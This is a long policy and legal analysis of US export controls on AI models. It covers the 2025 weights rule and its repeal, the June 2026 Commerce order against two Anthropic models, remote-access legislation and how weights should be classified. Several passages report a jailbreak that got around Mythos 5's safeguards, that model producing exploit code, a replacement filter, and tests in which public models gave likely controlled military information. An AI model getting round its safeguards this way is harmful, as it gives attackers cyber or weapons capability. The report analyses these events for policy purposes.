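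To explain the risk, the bureau described a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences that could help amateurs make weapons, but a specialized model like that can be far smaller than a leading chatbot. Biden's 2023 executive order had allowed for this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than the general one. The entry for weights had no lower threshold for biology. It would also have covered a closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations that could only forecast the weather.

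Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and usually do better when they use more computation on it. None of that computation counted under 4E091, because it takes place after training. Much of their skill also comes from a late stage of training in which the model attempts problems and developers reward the successful attempts. That stage did count, but it can use little computation compared with the skill it adds. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, a week after the rule took effect. It had built R1 by further training its earlier model V3, and reported that the score on a difficult high-school mathematics competition rose from 39 percent to 80 percent.

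DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. Training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations counting only the parameters in use, a thirtieth of the threshold, and 6 × 10²⁵ counting all of them, still below the threshold.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The Bureau of Industry and Security anticipated this and wrote a rule for it. If more than 10 percent of the student's training operations used unpublished data from a single teacher, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the student's total. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer also had to add all the operations used to train the teacher.

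In a hypothetical example, a student model with 70 billion parameters is trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Its closed teacher model has a trillion parameters and took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

| Tokens from the teacher | Share of training | Operations that counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 7 percent | 6.3 × 10²⁴, so not controlled |
| 2 trillion | 13 percent | About 2.1 × 10²⁶, so controlled |

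The second total includes about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for generating the text, at 2N per token. Because the total jumps at 10 percent, developers have an obvious way around the rule, which is to stay below that share, and distillation can work with far less data than that. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1 and reported large improvements in their reasoning. Those examples would be a tiny share of the text originally used to train the models. The rule would also have been difficult to enforce, since BIS would have had to find out where a foreign developer's training data came from.

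**Open-weight models.** V3 and R1 also undercut the assumption that a developer needs 10²⁶ operations to build something worth controlling. They did not disprove the link between compute and ability, which BIS had claimed only for a fixed model architecture. But architectures and methods improve, so over time a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models. The entry provided for raising the threshold as open models advanced, but not for lowering it. By late 2026 the best open-weight models came from Chinese companies and were some months behind the leading closed ones. American export law does not apply to these open-weight models once they are published.

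On this evidence, the threshold would have caught the largest American models reasonably well, but it would have been rather poor at identifying dangerous models in general. It was probably better suited to choosing which models the government should test than to deciding, without testing, which ones needed a license.

### Two days before the deadline

Companies never had to comply. On May 13, 2025, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and US allies. Most of those protests were probably about the chip limits, which affected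 far more companies than the entry for weights did.

Commerce made the announcement in a press release, which cannot repeal a regulation. It described the rescission as "announced" in one published version of the release and "initiated" in the other. It planned to publish a formal repeal and a replacement later, but a year after the announcement it had published neither, and the license requirement for weights was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

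In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, giving Congress a chance to reject it. GAO answered on May 12, 2026, treating the announcement as two decisions. It concluded that Commerce should have submitted the decision not to enforce the rule, because that decision was final, but had nothing to submit for the planned repeal, which was still pending.

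Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO pointed out that agencies usually exercise such discretion by setting priorities or delaying penalties. In 2024, for example, it had found that the Education Department did not need to submit a policy of temporarily sparing student borrowers from penalties, because they still owed the payments and interest kept building up. Commerce, by contrast, had suspended a whole set of obligations for everyone, with no end date. It had also told GAO that the suspension would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it hard to present the suspension as an internal matter.

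The decision clarified the position of AI developers but did not bring back enforcement. An American company that sent controlled weights to a customer in Brazil that spring without a license would have broken a rule that was legally in effect. Its only protection would have been the government's promise not to enforce it, which a later administration could have withdrawn.

ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations when Commerce sent its order to Anthropic in June 2026, but the order relied on other authority.

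### Removal in November 2026

BIS finally repealed the rule on November 19, 2026, as part of its interim final rule on remote access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security described this as formalizing the rescission it had announced 18 months earlier. An unusual detail appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026): the new rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence", under an executive order.)

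The repeal removed 4E091 and several license exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS kept some chip provisions, including the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing hardware. It did not write a new entry for weights.

The replacement controls the computing power used to train and run models. An exporter now needs a license to supply advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data center providing significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for significant computing power is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100s, chips commonly used to train AI models. At a typical rate of use, these chips would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the new control applies to much smaller projects than 4E091 did. The new control does not stop an American company from sending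 a finished model's weights abroad.

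## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In a letter dated June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide, and Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later. The order restricted foreign customers who used the models through an API. The rule that created ECCN 4E091, an entry that was still in the regulations but unenforced, had put no new limits on those customers. No court ruled on whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

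### Three letters in 18 days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday. It required an individual license to export, reexport or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered deemed exports and had no end date. Anthropic could apply for licenses through the government's usual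 online portal, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

The EAR's definition of a foreign person excludes US citizens and lawful permanent residents. An Anthropic engineer with a green card could therefore keep working with Fable, but a colleague on a temporary work visa could not.

Anthropic had no quick way to tell which customers the order covered. They register with an email address and never state a nationality, and as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out, a commercial VPN easily disguises where someone is. Blocking foreign connections would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign persons inside the United States. So Anthropic turned both models off for everyone that night, including Americans, whom the order did not restrict. Its older models stayed available. The UK's AI Security Institute,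 which had been evaluating the two models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Over the next two weeks Anthropic's staff met with officials almost daily. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 asking the government to lift the restrictions. Commerce did so in two steps:

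| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License required for every foreign person | License required for every foreign person |
| June 26 | No license for organizations on a government list, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees | No change |
| June 30 | No license required | No license required |

In the June 26 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic then restored Mythos for a set of US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable returned for users worldwide on July 1.

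The June 30 withdrawal was conditional. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick gave three commitments from Anthropic as the reason for the withdrawal: to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic no longer needed a license, but it had taken on duties that no export regulation imposed on its competitors.

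### What prompted the order

The government has not published its evidence. Much of its account comes from an unnamed official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official said that another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos (get around its safeguards), and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. According to this account, the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks.

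*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes a harsher account from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power.

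Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order. The company said that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It also said that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass.

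On June 30 Anthropic said that in one case Fable had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from the company's first statement. Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

If Anthropic's tests are right, controlling Fable did very little to keep this capability from anyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models it had tested, and the government has offered nothing comparable in reply. Officials could accept the comparison and still have been alarmed, because the tests show only what one technique unlocked. They may have been more worried that somebody had found a gap, within days of the launch, in the safeguards that restricted access to Mythos's abilities. Anthropic had said that people would probably find much broader bypasses eventually.

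The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company says that the government had helped test Fable before its release and had approved it. The same person says the administration first contacted Anthropic about the problem on June 12, the day of the letter. If so, Anthropic had at most hours to refuse anything. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the dates in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

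Anthropic eventually trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also refuses more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, examined both the old and the new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the government because Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later pointed to CAISI when a House member asked who in the department had assessed the risk.

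Some observers suspected that the order stemmed from a government grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk in March, after it sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found it unclear why Commerce had singled out one developer. The suspicion became harder to maintain on June 26, when OpenAI said that it was releasing its next models only to a small group of partners at the government's request, although Anthropic had received an order backed by criminal penalties rather than a request. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports a less sympathetic view from the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought that the government had come to see Anthropic's product as a munition because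 the company had advertised it as one.

### A worldwide rule from a provision about named countries

Lutnick's letter cited two legal powers. The first, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, allows an is-informed letter when there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that officials saw this risk, according to Reuters, and Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the claim some factual basis. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not identify the military-intelligence uses that concerned officials.

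Commerce had sent is-informed letters before, often to stop chip companies from selling to particular customers in China. Those restrictions roughly matched the risk. The June 12 letter applied equally to a Chinese intelligence officer, a Norwegian student and the British government's testing institute. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

The order's breadth has some justification. An item sent to a friendly country can end up in a hostile one, and diversion is far easier with a chatbot account than with a shipment of chips, since a user in Beijing can appear to be in Toronto. A ban that covered only the named countries would have been easy to evade. But the same reasoning applies everywhere, even in the United States. A US citizen could also ask Fable a question and forward the answer to Beijing, and the order did not prevent that. If the possibility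 of diversion from anywhere justifies a license requirement everywhere, the list of countries in section 744.22 no longer limits anything.

The order's withdrawal also fits the provision poorly. Lutnick withdrew it after what he called an "evaluation of the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion normally means that an item reaches someone other than the intended recipient. The main change Anthropic described was a better filter on what the model would do, rather than a check on who was using it.

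The other power, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, suits a worldwide rule better because its interim controls apply to the technology and do not depend on a list of countries. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before.

The four House members read section 4817 as requiring an interagency process and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology for control. They asked Lutnick whether Commerce had done both and, if not, what allowed it to skip them. Kessler partly answered at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, which S&P Global (2026) reported in July. He said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but Commerce does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter.

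That answer is reasonable for a letter under section 744.22(b), but it does not settle the House members' question about ECRA. If they have read the statute correctly, Commerce skipped the process required to use its broader power and could rely only on a provision written for a few countries.

Both arguments hold only if the models were subject to the EAR. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. To count as technology, a model has to be necessary for some other item, and the letter did not name any such item for Fable or Mythos.

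The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the published exclusion because so many people used Fable. This seems doubtful, since Anthropic let the public use the model but nobody could download or share a copy of it.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

If two Canadian programmers, one in Toronto and one in Seattle, each asked Fable to fix a bug, Commerce would need a different argument for each, because the letter uses the EAR's definitions. For the programmer in Toronto, it would have to show that Anthropic sent or took the model out of the United States. The Seattle case would require showing a deemed export, meaning that Anthropic released technology or source code to a foreign person. Yet both programmers just send text to a server and get text back, without ever seeing the weights, the architecture or the code.

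The letter's text required a license to export "the models" and did not mention prompts. A company willing to risk "prompt criminal and civil penalties" might have argued that ordinary use could continue. The June 26 letter made the government's view clearer by stating that a license was no longer required to export Mythos to the listed organizations and their foreign employees. Those organizations received access to the model, so the exemption makes little sense unless access counted as an export.

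Rozenshtein separates three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model. The weights are the easiest to fit into export law, whatever their exact category. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights alone would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company presumably needed to fix the problem. To justify the shutdown, Commerce needs a control on outputs or access.

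#### The government's case

Commerce can use distillation to argue that access to a model is itself a kind of release. A foreign laboratory that trains on enough of a model's answers acquires much of that model's ability without obtaining its weights. Anthropic has often complained that DeepSeek and others do this. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes the broader argument that giving someone access to an AI capability is much like giving them controlled technical knowledge.

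The argument has some force when applied to a customer who sends millions of queries, but almost none when applied to the programmer in Toronto, who learns how to fix one bug. Lutnick's letter neither limited the volume of queries nor required developers to watch for suspicious patterns, as a control aimed at distillation would.

The models' outputs are a more promising basis for the order. Some software for cyberattacks is controlled, so Rozenshtein suggests that an answer explaining how to develop it might itself be controlled technology. Commerce would not have to argue about release, because the model plainly gives its answer to the user, and an answer to a user in Toronto also leaves the United States.

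But this theory supports a much narrower order than Lutnick's, because it covers only particular answers and his letter named whole models. Most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with any item on the Commerce Control List. Even for hacking tools, BIS's 2021 rule lets companies send them to most countries without a license, and its controls exempt technology exchanged to report a vulnerability. To justify a ban on all foreign use on this theory, Commerce would have to show that Fable's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

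Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the practical case for the order. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if officials thought a bypass might give foreigners cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop the deemed exports first and argue about the technical merits later. That is a decent reason for acting quickly, but it does not help decide whether there was a deemed export to stop.

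#### The case against

BIS had already addressed nearly the same question in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. As Mayer Brown describes them, BIS took the position that remote access to cloud-based software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies across the industry relied on these opinions. An agency can change how it interprets its regulations, but BIS still had the opinions on its website when the letter went out and Lutnick threatened the company with prosecution for something very close to what they allowed.

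The 2016 rule that revised the EAR's definition of "release" supports the same conclusion. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained at the time that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not one either. Someone who uses Fable all day learns a lot about what it can do but very little about how Anthropic built it. The same passage weakens the theory about outputs, since an answer nobody has requested yet is at most potential access.

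Harvard Law Review also compares distillation with reverse engineering. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though a skilled programmer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answer one.

The comparison works well for the programmer in Seattle, because an American company could legally give her an entire compiled program, and Anthropic gives her much less. It doesn't help her counterpart in Toronto, because emailing object code to Canada is an export. In his case, the simpler argument against Commerce is that the model stayed on its server and only an answer went abroad.

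Commerce had the weaker case under the regulations in force in June 2026. Some of a model's answers might count as exports of controlled technology, but letting foreigners use a model does not look like exporting it.

The government does regulate some cloud services under another law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers many kinds of transaction besides exports. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia, for example, include some cloud services. Harvard Law Review argues that the Act would have been an even weaker basis for the Anthropic order. Congress has barred the President from using it to restrict "informational materials", which might well include a chatbot's answers, and the Act has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

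### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the order, the House voted to give Commerce the power that Lutnick, in his letter, assumed the department already had. The vote, on January 12, 2026, was 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would amend ECRA to let Commerce regulate "remote access" alongside exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Remote access would mean a foreign person using a network to reach an item subject to US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The Secretary would also have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, but would not need their approval.

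If Fable is an item subject to the EAR, both Canadians would fall under this definition because both use the model remotely, and it would no longer matter whether they were in Toronto or Seattle. Commerce would still have to establish that a model is such an item, and the bill does not mention models.

Supporters were mainly concerned about chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced American chips can often rent time on them in a data center abroad. An endorsement from the advocacy group FDD Action, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), calls this a "dangerous loophole" in export control law.

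Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. The bill is fairly good evidence of what House members believed, but a court might not give it much weight, because only one chamber has passed it and legislators sometimes vote to give an agency a power it arguably already has, to remove doubt.

The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in late June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. The committee also had a companion bill, S. 3519, which Senators McCormick, Wyden, Cotton and Coons introduced in December 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Meanwhile, BIS found another way to limit what Chinese companies can rent. Its November 2026 rule regulates the sale of chips to data centers, so BIS did not need the bill's authority to issue it.

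### The Legion lawsuit

The one lawsuit that might have tested the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Legion is an American company, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23, and Anthropic was not a party. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web. It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction.

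Legion argued that the order exceeded Commerce's statutory authority, that giving someone access to a model is not a release, and that the models and their answers are informational materials. It had good arguments about the meaning of "export", but it might have struggled to get a judge to rule on them. The states' challenge to Commerce's gun-file rule had already failed in the Ninth Circuit because of ECRA's exemption from APA review. That decision did not bind the court in Washington, but the judge there would have had to address the same statutory text. Even without the APA, courts can sometimes hear a claim that an official acted entirely outside the law, though such claims seldom succeed.

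The judge did not have to decide any of this because Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that "This case was never just about Legion". She warned that every company building on American AI faces the same threat of disruption until policymakers set clear rules.

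At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy in private letters to individual companies. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. For now, he pointed to the President's June 2 executive order, which lets developers volunteer their models for government review before release. Another Democrat, Ami Bera, asked what would make the next developer submit a model. Kessler replied that BIS had shown companies it has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer does not volunteer it for review.

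## Whether weights are technology, software or defense articles

The Commerce Department classified the weights of the largest closed models as technology in January 2025. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to get licenses for two whole models, without stating what kind of item a model was. No entry on the Commerce Control List has covered weights since the Bureau of Industry and Security removed ECCN 4E091 in November. The bureau's glossary had defined "model weights" only by reference to that entry. Anyone classifying a weights file now has to use the general definitions, which were not written for such files.

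### What depends on the label

Suppose an AI company in San Francisco employs an engineer on a work visa who was born a Chinese citizen and is now only a Canadian citizen. She opens a file of unpublished weights at her desk.

| If the weights are | Opening the file in California | Emailing it to an office in Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Technology under the EAR | A deemed export to Canada | An export |
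| Source code under the EAR | A deemed export to Canada | An export |
| Object code under the EAR | Not an export | An export |
| Technical data under the ITAR | A deemed export to Canada and to China | An export |

China appears in the last row because State and Commerce treat nationality differently. Commerce considers only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. State's ITAR rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and Definitions*, counts every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency.

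The first three rows matter little in practice today, because weights that no entry describes are EAR99 and usually need no license. They would matter again if Commerce listed weights or sent a company another is-informed letter. Under 4E091, most AI companies could ignore the problem because BIS exempted their permanent employees. The June letter to Anthropic initially had no such exemption. If weights are object code, Anthropic's foreign engineers in California could have kept opening Fable's weights without a license, because showing them the file would not have been an export. The letter might still have covered any source code they saw.

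The label also affects foreign companies that build on American weights. A foreign product with a small enough share of controlled US content is outside the EAR. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company must file a one-time report before relying on this allowance for technology. Software requires no such report.

### The case for technology

Under the EAR, technology is information necessary for developing, producing, using or operating an item, and "item" includes software. When the Bureau of Industry and Security created 4E091, it described AI models as "software programs that comprise a series of mathematical operations". Training sets the weights, which make the results of some operations count more than others. Before training, the program's output is largely meaningless. On this account, weights are technology because they are information necessary to operate the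 program, which is the item.

This argument would partly answer Mayer Brown's objection that the June letter named no item for which the models were necessary, because for weights at least, Commerce could name the program that runs them.

However, this argument would make every data file that a program needs count as technology, which would leave the category with hardly any limits. A navigation app needs its map file and a spell checker needs its word list, but few people would call either file information about how to operate the program.

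The case for treating weights as technology is stronger when it rests on what people can make from them. A developer with the weights can fine-tune them into a new model at a small fraction of the original cost. Under a note in the EAR glossary, changing an item's design creates a new item, and the technology for the changed design counts as technology for developing or producing that new item. The original weights are plausibly information that the developer needs to make the new model. This argument comes closer to the ordinary idea of technology as know-how that lets a competitor build something, and it describes much of what a foreign laboratory would gain by stealing the file.

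Even if weights are technology, they do not easily fit the entries that remain on the list. Many of those entries cover only technology that is "required" for a listed item, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. A model that is good at writing exploits could fall under the existing controls on technology for developing intrusion software even if it has other uses, because "required" technology may be shared among different products. But the government would have to show that the weights are peculiarly responsible for the exploits, which is hard if the same weights can also be used to write payroll software and a skilled programmer could write the exploits without them. Commerce avoided this problem in 4E091 by naming weights directly, and would probably have to do so again.

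Even then, BIS treated weights partly as a manufactured product, not only as know-how. Its foreign direct product rule for 4E091 applied to weights "produced by" a plant, meaning a facility containing controlled chips. It also covered weights after quantization, which stores the numbers less precisely to make the file smaller. A regulator would describe a manufactured product and its later versions in the same way. The two views are compatible, since one company's product can be another's technology, but they show that the label was partly a choice.

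### The case for software

Calling weights software is attractive because the file lets a computer do something it could not do before. President Clinton used similar reasoning in 1996, when he told Commerce to control encryption source code because of its functional capacity. The software label would also fully answer Mayer Brown's objection, because software does not have to be necessary for some other item.

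Weights are hard to classify as software because software is defined as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions. A model's code contains the instructions to multiply and add, and the weights are the numbers that the code multiplies by. The EAR glossary makes much the same distinction for machine tools, where numerical control "makes use of numeric data" and a part program is "an ordered set of instructions". G-code for a gun receiver is a set of instructions in this sense, but a file of weights looks much more like numeric data.

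However, a developer could easily move the line between instructions and data by compiling a model's code and weights into one executable file, which would clearly be object code. Splitting that file in two would not change how the weights function, so it would be odd if it changed their legal class. A judge might therefore treat a separate weights file as part of a program distributed in pieces. BIS's description of models as software programs would support that argument, but its decision to put weights in a technology entry would weaken it.

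Classifying weights as software might also give Commerce more power than developers expect. Under section 734.19, a key that lets a customer use software has the same classification as the software. BIS wrote this rule for license keys, but officials could try to apply it to the key a customer uses to access a hosted model.

### The case for treating weights like object code

Training turns code and data into weights, much as a compiler turns source code into object code. In both cases, the result is a file that a machine can use but a person cannot usefully read. An engineer can run a compiled program without learning much about how its developers built it, which is presumably why the deemed-export rule excludes object code. Someone who opens a file of weights can likewise read through the numbers without learning what data the company used or how it ran the training.

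This is the best argument about the rule's purpose, but it conflicts with the rule's wording. Object code is an "equipment executable form" of source code that a programming system has compiled. No processor can execute weights on their own. Training also differs from compiling, which translates steps that a programmer wrote, because nobody writes the steps that a trained model follows.

Weights also differ from object code in how people modify them. Programmers seldom edit object code and instead return to the source, which is one reason a company can distribute compiled programs and keep control of their design. AI developers change weights directly through fine-tuning, and so can anyone else who has the file. They can remove the model's safeguards or train it for a new task without seeing the original data. This makes weights more like source code, although they are hardly the "convenient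 expression" of a process that the definition of source code requires.

Technology is the best fit of the three under the current EAR definitions, mainly because the other two depend on instructions that a weights file does not contain. The fit is awkward, and BIS could change the classification with a one-line definition. Until it does, a cautious company would treat unpublished weights as technology, since that is the only label Commerce has ever given them and it makes them subject to the deemed-export rule.

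### When a model is tied to a weapon

The distinction between technology and software matters much less under the ITAR, because the definition in eCFR's *Technical data* can cover both and has no exception for object code. Classification depends instead on how closely the model relates to an item on the US Munitions List.

Many entries on that list use the phrase "specially designed". eCFR's *Specially designed* gives the ITAR test, which has the same two parts as the Commerce test. The second part excludes general-purpose software and software whose developer knew that people would use it with both listed and unlisted products.

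An ordinary chatbot should pass easily. Selling it to the Pentagon as well does not change that, provided the developer expected both military and civilian uses while building it. As under the Commerce test, the proof must be documents from the time of development, such as contracts or marketing plans.

At the other extreme, a company trains a network to recognize tanks in video from an armed drone. The company made the network for use in a defense article, and the purpose of the training was to give it that ability. The ITAR also treat firmware directly related to a listed system as part of that system, so weights programmed into the drone's circuits would legally be part of the drone.

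The result could be different if the company installed an unmodified pedestrian detector that carmakers already use. The test excludes software with the same function, performance and form as software used in an unlisted product already in production. The company would lose that exclusion if it retrained the detector on tanks.

The State Department has generally described the machine rather than the AI when listing autonomous systems. Citing their potential for weaponization, the State Department (2025) kept uncrewed, untethered vessels on the list if they weigh more than 3,000 pounds and can operate without human interaction for over 24 hours or 70 nautical miles. Even a small, unremarkable model trained to pilot such a vessel would fall under the ITAR because of its link to the vessel.

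#### Models fine-tuned on controlled data

The hardest case lies between the chatbot and the drone. Suppose a US defense contractor takes an open-weight model and trains it further on restricted repair manuals for a fighter jet, so that mechanics can ask it questions. The manuals are technical data, which the ITAR control in any physical form. If the model can recite the right procedure for replacing a part, the weights store that procedure somehow, although nobody could find it by reading the numbers. Sending the weights to a repair shop in Spain would arguably export the manuals too.

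Training does not reliably copy text, which weakens the argument. The model might have memorized whole pages, or it might have learned little more than the vocabulary. The contractor can question the model to find out, but failing to extract a procedure does not prove that it is absent. The ITAR do not specify how much a file must retain to be controlled. Under the ITAR, however, a defense article stays controlled after someone integrates it into another item, and there is no general exception for small amounts.

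Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* (2026) says that weights may be controlled if they "reflect controlled system characteristics or operational capabilities", and that classification depends on what a file contains rather than its type. The second point is sound, but the first is too broad if "reflect" covers anything a model learned from public sources, because information in the public domain is not technical data. A model trained on magazine articles about the same jet might output its range and top speed without containing anything that State controls.

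The contractor should probably treat the fine-tuned weights as technical data. It could also store the changes from fine-tuning in a small separate file, called an adapter, and restrict only that file, leaving the general model as it was.

### Listing a frontier model as a munition

A general-purpose model is not tied to a weapon on the Munitions List, so the State Department would have to list the model itself. According to eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, an item qualifies if it provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage such that it warrants control". The department would put the model in Category XXI, a holding category, until it amended the appropriate part of the list. Officials would consider what the model can do and how other countries control such items. Having civilian customers would not exempt the model, because intended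 use is not by itself a factor.

The government has already made much of the argument for listing. In the 2025 rule on weights, BIS cited an assessment by the Director of National Intelligence that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, support powerful cyberattacks and help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asserted an unacceptable risk that Anthropic's models would go to foreign military intelligence. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in an enemy's networks could plausibly be described as providing a "critical advantage".

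But such an advantage may not last. The Arms Export Control Act requires periodic reviews to find items that no longer belong on the list, as the State Department explained in its 2025 revisions. State removed most civilian firearms because they no longer met the standard for listing. Since the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, a listing based on a model's abilities could be out of date soon after State drafted it.

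Listing the weights as a defense article would also subject products that contain them to the ITAR, because a defense article remains controlled inside another item. A dental-appointment app that shipped with the weights would be covered, for example. Helping a foreign customer use a defense article is a "defense service" that needs the State Department's approval, so a developer would have to get permission before showing a Belgian bank how to get better answers from the model. These rules make sense for missile parts, but they would come close to banning foreign sales of a product with hundreds of millions of users.

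Friling Law bases its analysis on the regulations and cites no State Department ruling on an AI model. A developer who wants an official answer can file a commodity jurisdiction request about its own model. The government used Commerce's powers for weights in 2025 and for Anthropic's models in 2026, which suggests that it did not regard either as munitions. This is the best evidence of the government's view, but it does not bind State, and an item can move from one agency's list to the other's after years, as encryption did.

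### Controlled answers from an uncontrolled model

A model can be classified as EAR99 and still give someone an answer that is technical data. Neither regime's definition depends on who or what produced the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a detailed schematic for a missile guidance system is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document.

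The Law Reform Institute tested whether this happens by questioning publicly available models from four leading US developers about several categories of the Munitions List. It worked with an expert who had analyzed commodity jurisdiction cases for the State Department. The testers asked plainly and didn't try to get around any safeguards. Each model, in at least one category, produced information that the testers thought the State Department would probably control.

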